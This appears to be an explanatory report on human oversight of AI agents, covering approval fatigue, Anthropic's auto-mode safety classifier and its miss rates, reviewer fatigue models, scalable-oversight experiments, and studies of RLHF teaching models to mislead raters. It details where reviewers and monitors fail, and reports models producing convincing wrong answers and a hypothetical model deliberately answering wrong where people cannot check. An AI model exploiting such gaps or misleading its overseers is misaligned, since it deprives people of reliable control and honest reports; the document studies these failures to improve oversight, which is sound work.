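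Clean reviews are weaker evidence if the developer skimmed. At a pace that catches only 14% of errors, fifty clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of over 40%. Careless checking therefore makes an agent look more reliable than it is, which seems to justify even less checking. A developer who stops reviewing gets no new evidence, so silent defects can become more common after a model update or a move to harder tasks without the developer finding out.

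The calculation also treats every piece of work separately, but AI errors are often correlated. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misunderstood how the company encrypts its data and will therefore make the same $5,000 mistake in each of its next 100 changes. The chance of an error in any one change is still 5%, so by the rule above no single review is worth $200. But if the developer finds the mistake in the first change, they can prevent the rest, so the expected saving from that review is 5% × 60% × $500,000, or $15,000, a hundred times the $150 in the table. The second and third reviews are worth less if the first finds nothing, so it is best to review some of the work, even from an agent that is very reliable on average.

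In the experiment with the analysts, a coin flip decided which option each person's agent would favour, so the agents' preferences largely cancelled out across the group, but an agent in ordinary use may favour the same option for everyone. Each analyst could reasonably accept that option if it was defensible, and a whole field could then make the same choice without anyone having considered the alternative.

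An agent can also make errors of the kind its overseer is bad at catching. If the developer knows little about cryptography, a review might catch only 10% of the encryption errors. Even at an error rate of 20%, the expected saving would be $100, which is less than the cost of the review. The developer would be right not to spend two hours reviewing the code, but someone who understands encryption would still need to check it.

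Finally, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one harmed by a mistake. In the Tempe crash, for example, the operator was unhurt. Suppose an error costs $50,000, mostly to customers whose data leaks, and the developer's team bears a tenth of that. At an error rate of 5%, a review saves $1,500 in expectation, far more than it costs. But the team's share of the saving is $150, less than the review costs, so the team is better off skipping it.

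## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions one by one?

Before a coding agent runs a command or changes a file, it stops and shows the developer the action. The developer can allow it once, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Answering an approval prompt takes seconds, compared with hours for reviewing 400 lines of code. Claude Code, the agent in the experiment with the analysts, asked for approval by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving its individual and team subscribers to an automated check.

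An approval prompt lets the developer stop a harmful action before it happens, but only if the developer reads the prompt. A long session can include hundreds of prompts, which leads to approval fatigue, a loss of scrutiny. This differs from the vigilance decrement because the person has too many things to answer, whereas Mackworth's observers had almost nothing to report. The most widely quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

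### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful person would approve most of them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses every harmful request and no others approves 99.9%. By that standard, people who approve 93% refuse too many, though presumably they also turn down actions that are safe but unhelpful.

Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each refuses 70. The first reads every request and refuses nine of the harmful ones and 61 others. The second pays no attention and refuses 70 at random, which gives only about an even chance of stopping at least one of the ten. Both approve 93% of requests, so to tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

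Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. The same people evidently do object when asked about something they care about. But some of the gap would exist even if people read everything with equal care, because a plan involves many choices people can disagree about, and some actions, such as listing the files in a folder, involve none.

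*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, concludes that people may approve actions repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent work without asking, but they also interrupt it more often. They have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and their approval rate is a poor measure of how well they monitor.

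*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how much damage the prompts prevented.

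A prompt may also fail to remind the developer of what the agent did earlier. Reading a password file and uploading a file to a public site may each be a normal part of a task, but together they can expose the passwords. The baseline in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a conventional prompt that shows none of the agent's earlier actions.

### What Anthropic built in response

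In auto mode, a second AI system handles most approvals, using a classifier that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no approval. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage checks them again.

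In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, which gives them an advantage over any classifier in judging consent. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

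### How many dangerous commands people catch

Few people seem to read that carefully. In a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

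The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so combining their review with the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results probably understate how well people catch dangerous commands in ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and someone whose database was at stake might look more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, even the freshest testers missed five out of six commands, and low stakes alone seem unlikely to explain that.

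Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

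People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these overreaching actions (96 of 238).

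Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were objectionable, so participants had good reason to expect more. There were also only 18 prompts, written in plain language. A developer at work faces conditions much closer to those of Anthropic's testers, with many technical requests and very few harmful ones.

Yan's results also suggest that asking less often does not by itself stop people from approving excessive actions. Another group first set rules for types of action (allow, ask or never), which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. That group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, nine out of ten of them by approving them at the prompt. Most participants had chosen "ask" for most types of action, which put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer.

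Human review does sometimes stop serious harm. During a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused a harmful code change that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Reviewers over several months

Approval fatigue may also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents in public projects during 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. The other reviews asked for changes or only left comments. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines over the same period. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

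Yu and colleagues interpret the drop in comments as a sign that people were inspecting the code less closely. But better code could also explain the drop, because reviewers who find fewer faults write fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. The change was also modest. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), puts it at a quarter of a standard deviation and suggests this may be too small to show up in the wording of people's comments.

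The median time between the submission of a change and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which points to workload. Reviewers were commenting less, so changes probably spent the extra hours waiting in a queue.

### Overseeing an agent in a biology laboratory

Overseeing an agent involves more than approving single actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. Its cases cover auditing, monitoring and steering (giving the agent instructions beforehand).

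In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the result. But when the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

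Auditing the work of AI agents can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents gave a two-word answer to a question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words. That takes almost half an hour at 250 words a minute, and checking whether the messages were true would take longer.

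Another task was to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher relied on a simple graph to monitor this work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on the graph should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong. But some errors leave the graph looking normal. For example, one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooks this when it moves data between them shifts every label by one video frame. The program still runs without an error message.

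The researchers disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions when steering an agent. An agent with brief instructions had to guess more, and it did slightly worse in a small trial. Detailed instructions cost more to run and took the scientists more work, and they could contain so much of the solution that the agent had little left to do. An overseer who writes down every step to prevent errors loses much of the benefit of delegating.

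Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh conclude that a person needs both knowledge and control to intervene usefully. An approval prompt or a pause button offers some control, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. These cases come from one laboratory whose staff were testing agents and so were looking for faults. Scientists who only wanted the result might never have found out about the single fly. The cases show what kinds of error a check of the output can miss, but not how often such errors occur.

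### Confidence without detection

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people miss silent defects. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks in two others, and failed the checks in the last two, where a comment explained the problem. The researchers varied the order and told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

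Each participant did one task of each kind, saw how the three solutions turned out, and then did three more. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one result was missing). The success rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose.

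Participants could rarely tell when they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their first-round results barely changed their average confidence on these tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09. An employer would therefore learn very little by asking developers whether they were sure.

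Time on task was a better indicator of whether participants resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference must be the time taken to repair the code, so five more minutes of checking wouldn't necessarily have revealed the other defects.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to spot the mistake in the code, or try a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero.

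| How far participants got | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, including two by other routes | 10 | 18 |

People checked about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they chose better tests and understood the results better. In the first round, four people had evidence of the defect on their screens and didn't recognise it. The experiment itself may have caused some of the improvement. One participant said that the first-round results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work rarely get a list of the silent defects they have just accepted, and far fewer than one in three of their tasks contain a defect.

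People seemed to be more careful for a short time after a visible failure. When a silent defect came straight after a task that had failed its checks, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). This looks like automation complacency returning after a single correct task, but the samples are small. The 50% comes from twelve people and the 9% from only six, and two more resolved defects in the smaller group would have tripled its rate.

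Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round resolved 39% of these defects, which also casts doubt on the fall to 9%. If the effect of a failure wore off, the rate should return to about 39%. A fall to 9% would mean that one correct task left people less careful than if they had seen no failure. That is possible, but the small numbers are a more likely explanation.

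### Can more review make a system less safe?

If each approval uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about harmless actions makes it more likely that the reviewer will miss a harmful one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. The reviewer is fully reliable for the first C reviews, after which reliability falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches 0.2. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at the nth review is therefore

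r(n) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)].

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. At the 45th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%. From the 65th onward, it stays at 20%.

Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI system scored the risk of each action, and only those scoring above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer sees more actions and tires sooner. The table shows the threshold that worked best for each of three values of C.

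| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions reviews the last 61 at the lowest level of reliability, and their average reliability is 48%. If only 64% of the actions go to the reviewer, only 16 of the 80 reviews are at the lowest level, and the average rises to nearly 65%. This gain in reliability more than makes up for the dangerous actions that the reviewer never sees.

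In this model, an extra review does harm only by tiring the reviewer before later ones. If the riskiest actions came first, adding harmless ones at the end would take time without reducing safety. But an agent usually waits for an answer before it continues, so the reviewer has to take the requests in the order they come.

Whether filtering requests before review improves safety depends on how many harmful ones the filter misses and how quickly the reviewer tires. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and the harmful ones are spread evenly. A reviewer with C = 25 who sees them all catches 56% of the harmful ones. If a filter sends the reviewer only 40 requests, the reviewer catches 94% of the harmful ones among them, so the filter improves safety as long as it wrongly approves fewer than 41% of the harmful requests. A reviewer with C = 100 would catch every harmful request without a filter,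 so any filter that missed one would reduce safety.

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The labels are also open to dispute, because Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous, and three simulated reviewers (an AI model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer) agreed only moderately with one another. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate the argument and don't estimate how real reviewers perform.

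The idea of a reviewer who tires with each case comes from research on learning to defer, in which an AI system learns when to decide for itself and when to pass a case to a human expert. Earlier methods assumed that the expert always performs equally well. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a system called FALCON. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, reaches a peak and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%. Only referred cases add to the fatigue, so FALCON has to account for how each referral will affect the expert's later decisions. It classified images more accurately than methods that ignored fatigue, but the tests used simulated experts that tired as the model assumed.

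Neither model accounts for recovery during a session, although a half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. C, the number of cases before fatigue, also seems to vary widely with the work. The English mammogram readers detected cancers at a steady rate over as many as 200 cases, which would put their C far above 50.

Anthropic's experiment comes closer to the task Turan had in mind. The share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught fell from 17% to 5%, a relative drop of about 70%, which is roughly what the model with C = 25 predicts by the 60th review. But Turan's reviewer starts out catching 100%. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, the filter has to provide nearly all of the protection, and saving the reviewer's attention for the riskiest requests can add only a little. Finding out why fresh reviewers approve clearly dangerous commands would then matter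 more than giving them fewer prompts.

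## Can people judge work they could not have done themselves?

A rested reviewer with few prompts to answer can still approve bad work if they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. The developer who read line 310 slowly and accepted the unsafe encryption had this problem. More overseers will have it as AI systems take on work that the people checking it could not do.

Hopes of supervising such systems rest largely on the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote "Evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He called this a very general principle and thought it also held for alignment research.

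### Why checking should be easier

The usual argument, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) sketches, is that producing something involves a search that checking it doesn't. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour because most of the numbers one could write in are wrong, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it.

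AI developers already rely on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. A common technique is to have a model write many answers and then select the best, which only works if selecting a good answer is easier than writing one at the first attempt. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this premise the working assumption behind several such methods.

Some direct evidence comes from AI models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve hard mathematics problems and then mark their own solutions step by step. All three judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right when solving. But a model that marked every step as correct would already match its own success rate, because it would be right about all the correct steps, so the models only had to do slightly better than that to get this result.

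The premise that judging work is easier than doing it also has exceptions. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discussed encryption and signatures. Scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He argued that the exceptions matter only if they include the work people want to supervise, and that academic research isn't one of them.

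Judging can also be harder than doing when a task has many good answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can be hard to draw. Someone writing a plan needs to find only one good plan, while a reviewer has to be able to judge any plan they are given.

### A proof and a research plan

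Checking is easiest when a fixed rule determines whether the work is right, as with a machine-checked proof. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule, rejecting the proof if any step fails. A person who could neither find nor follow the proof can still rely on the result, and a longer proof takes that person no more effort.

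*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) objects that if an AI system writes formal proofs too long for anyone to read, people have to trust the system they wanted to evaluate. That seems wrong about the proof itself, because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But someone does have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a theorem that involves subtraction may be weaker than it looks. Reading the statement takes some expertise, though usually much less than reading the proof.

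No program can check a research plan in this way. The plan's merit may become clear only years later, so a reviewer has to predict how the work will turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested such predictions over a shorter period. In the study, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and then the finished projects.

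Beforehand, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective, giving them an average score of 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the reviewers had been about right about the experts' ideas but had overrated the model's, which is the more worrying mistake for anyone who wants to supervise AI research by reading proposals.

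People and machines can get better at such predictions if they learn how earlier ones turned out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests AI agents on choosing between two directions partway through a long task, using the recorded outcome to label the better one. Advice from a model trained to make these judgements raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. A person reviewing plans that take ten years to produce results sees very few outcomes to learn from.

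Much of the work people will want to supervise is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a plan. Tests can show part of whether code works, for example, and *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that even within alignment research, some parts are easier to evaluate than others. Experiments are needed to find out how well non-experts can check this kind of work.

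### Sandwiching

An experiment on supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors needs someone who knows the right answers to score them. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI system is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the system without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

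One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. A language model is trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and nonsense from social media. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice. If doctors confirmed that they had, the same technique might later work on questions that no doctor can answer.

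*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version of this experiment. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, with and without a chatbot they could question freely. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to answer.

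| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best result on its own. This was encouraging because the participants were not experts and did nothing more than talk with the model. They reported that it helped to ask the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, and to reset the conversation and ask again to see whether it was consistent.

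Each result comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring too high unaided (84% and 89%), since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. The participants' job was also easier than an overseer's, because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% without the chatbot, slightly below their accuracy, to 80% with it, slightly above their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues did not think that conversation alone would be enough to supervise more capable systems.

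The chatbot dates from 2022 and was far weaker than current models, so the scores are out of date. The participants' method still matters, because a method that relies on the model's weakness will stop working as models improve.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In the transcripts from *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), longer conversations went with worse answers to the exam questions, although one might expect the opposite if cross-examination explained the participants' success. Participants who ended up with the correct answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. On the story questions, where nobody could know the answer in advance, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

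Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The transcripts fit this but don't prove it, because hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. In that case, some of the participants' questioning of the model could still have been useful.

A rough calculation shows that the strategy is enough to produce the reported score. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. They scored 57.2% alone, so

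k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.572,

which gives k = 0.43. Now suppose the participant answers those 43% and copies the model on the other 57%, where the model is right 57.2% of the time. Together they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The real participants scored 75.4%.

Combining two sources that are each right 57% of the time can raise accuracy to 76%, even if no one examines any arguments. The gain arises because the sources contain different information, and it shrinks as the model improves.

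| Model's accuracy | Person and model together | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 points |
| 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

The table favors the person by assuming that the model makes mistakes as often on questions the person can answer as on other questions. As models improve, the mistakes that ordinary people can spot will probably disappear first, and once a model knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero.

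At every level in the table, the person catches none of the model's errors on the 57% of questions they can't answer. If a model deliberately answered all of those questions wrong, the team would score 43%, worse than the 57% the person scores alone, and the person couldn't notice. The combined score can therefore be high even when there is no oversight on the questions where people need it.

Other research on people working with AI has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

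### Helping people to check

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions chosen so that participants would know few of the answers. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and picked questions so that the model's answers were right exactly 75% of the time.

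In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with the model. Half of them also read arguments that the model had written for both options. Alone, participants were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, those who had not seen the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had seen them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly either.

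A longer version of the paper (2025) helps explain why people did worse than the model they were checking. Each participant had one question that the model had already answered wrongly, 192 in all, and Recchia and colleagues report that participants got 72 of these right. But given their overall score of 71%, participants must also have failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. These new mistakes outnumbered the corrections, so participants would have scored higher by copying the model.

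Forty of the 72 corrections came from real checking. Participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or did both. These 40 were about one in five of the questions the model had got wrong. In another 20 cases the model just gave the right answer when the participant asked, and the rest were slips or luck. Recchia and colleagues expect this kind of checking to work less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or one that is competent at deception.

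Seeing arguments for both sides made people less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. This fits the idea behind debate, but it comes from an exploratory analysis in which each person had only one such question.

#### Confidence after research

The main experiment gave people far better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each one, they read the model's answer, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without AI. Half of them also got a list of six questions, written by the model, that they could look into. In total, the participants did around 1,700 hours of research.

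They ended up with 74% of the answers right, or 73% if they had the list, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer unread. A separate group of ten people who did the same research without seeing the model's answer also scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Because the group was so small, its true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, so the comparison can't show whether the model's answers helped or hurt.

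Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they first read it and again after they did their research. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but it still rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant said they had concluded that the AI's answer was correct because nothing they found specifically disputed it.

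That reasoning has some merit. Suppose every answer makes ten claims, and all ten are true if the answer is right but only nine if it is wrong. A participant who is 75% confident in an answer checks three claims at random and finds them all true. This would happen with every right answer but only 70% of wrong ones, so the participant's confidence should rise to 81%, even if the answer is wrong. In the other 30% of wrong answers, the participant finds the false claim and should lose all confidence. Averaged over wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 57%.

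The average rose in the experiment. Participants must have missed evidence against the model, explained it away, or given too much weight to finding none. Limited competence probably contributed as well as bias, since a person who doesn't know the law of evidence may read the decisive rule without recognizing it. The finding rests on only 12 wrong answers, and some of them may have been especially hard to refute online.

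The list of suggested questions didn't help, and participants in the first wave were slightly less accurate with it. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. People who worked through the list may have spent their 20 minutes on the other 61%. In the second wave, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and the difference in accuracy disappeared, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

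Recchia and colleagues warn against reading too much into the lack of benefit. They tested two simple methods on questions with two options, and they write that the results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They did not test debates with several rounds, and expert judges or easier questions might give different results. But they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any method had worked better than simply showing people a leading model's own answer. A method that does no better than this adds work for the overseer without improving their judgement.

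### When approval becomes the target

Unlike the reviewing discussed so far, training a model on people's ratings changes the work being reviewed. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce work that gets a high predicted rating. If raters make mistakes, the first model can learn to produce work that is rated highly because of them.

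Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to solve programming problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. These judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

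| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of how people judged similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of what chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra approvals weren't due to less effort.

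Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests but fail harder tests the reviewer hadn't thought of. The programs were also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. On the story questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often.

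#### A challenge to the experiment

The results on the story questions are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards was not given the story at all, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. As a result, the trained model could learn only to sound convincing.

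Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story setups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had not improved. They did not repeat the part with human reviewers. The programming setup was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short, and they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect there.

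A reply from Wen and colleagues appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had hidden the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, because raters are often in that position. But it doesn't address the problem of a model that also can't see the story, which the original paper did not mention.

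Neither side disputes that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. It is still unclear how strongly ordinary training leads models to mislead people. The evidence so far suggests that a model may mostly learn to give correct answers when it can, and otherwise learn to give answers that only look correct. Answers that only look correct become more likely as people give models harder tasks.

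#### Why the remaining errors are the hidden ones

A model's errors can become concentrated among the kinds reviewers miss, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, 20 contain a visible error and 20 contain a hidden one. Reviewers approve every correct answer and catch 90% of the visible errors but 20% of the hidden ones, so they approve 78 answers: 60 correct, 2 with visible errors and 16 with hidden ones. If training makes the model produce answers in the same proportions as the approved ones, and the process repeats, the mix changes as follows.

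| | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Share of all errors that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| After one round | 77% | 3% | 21% | 28% |
| After two rounds | 82% | 0.3% | 18% | 21% |

The training reduces the share of wrong answers from 40% to 18%. But nearly all the remaining errors are hidden, so reviewers who once caught more than half of the errors now catch about a fifth, even though their ability hasn't changed. A second reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge would add little, because the errors are systematic and anyone who lacks that knowledge would miss the same ones.

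The outcome is worse on tasks the model can't do. If half of its answers have visible errors and half have hidden ones, reviewers approve 45% of them. After one round of training, 89% have hidden errors and reviewers approve 72%, although every answer is still wrong. Something similar happened in the experiment with the shortened stories.

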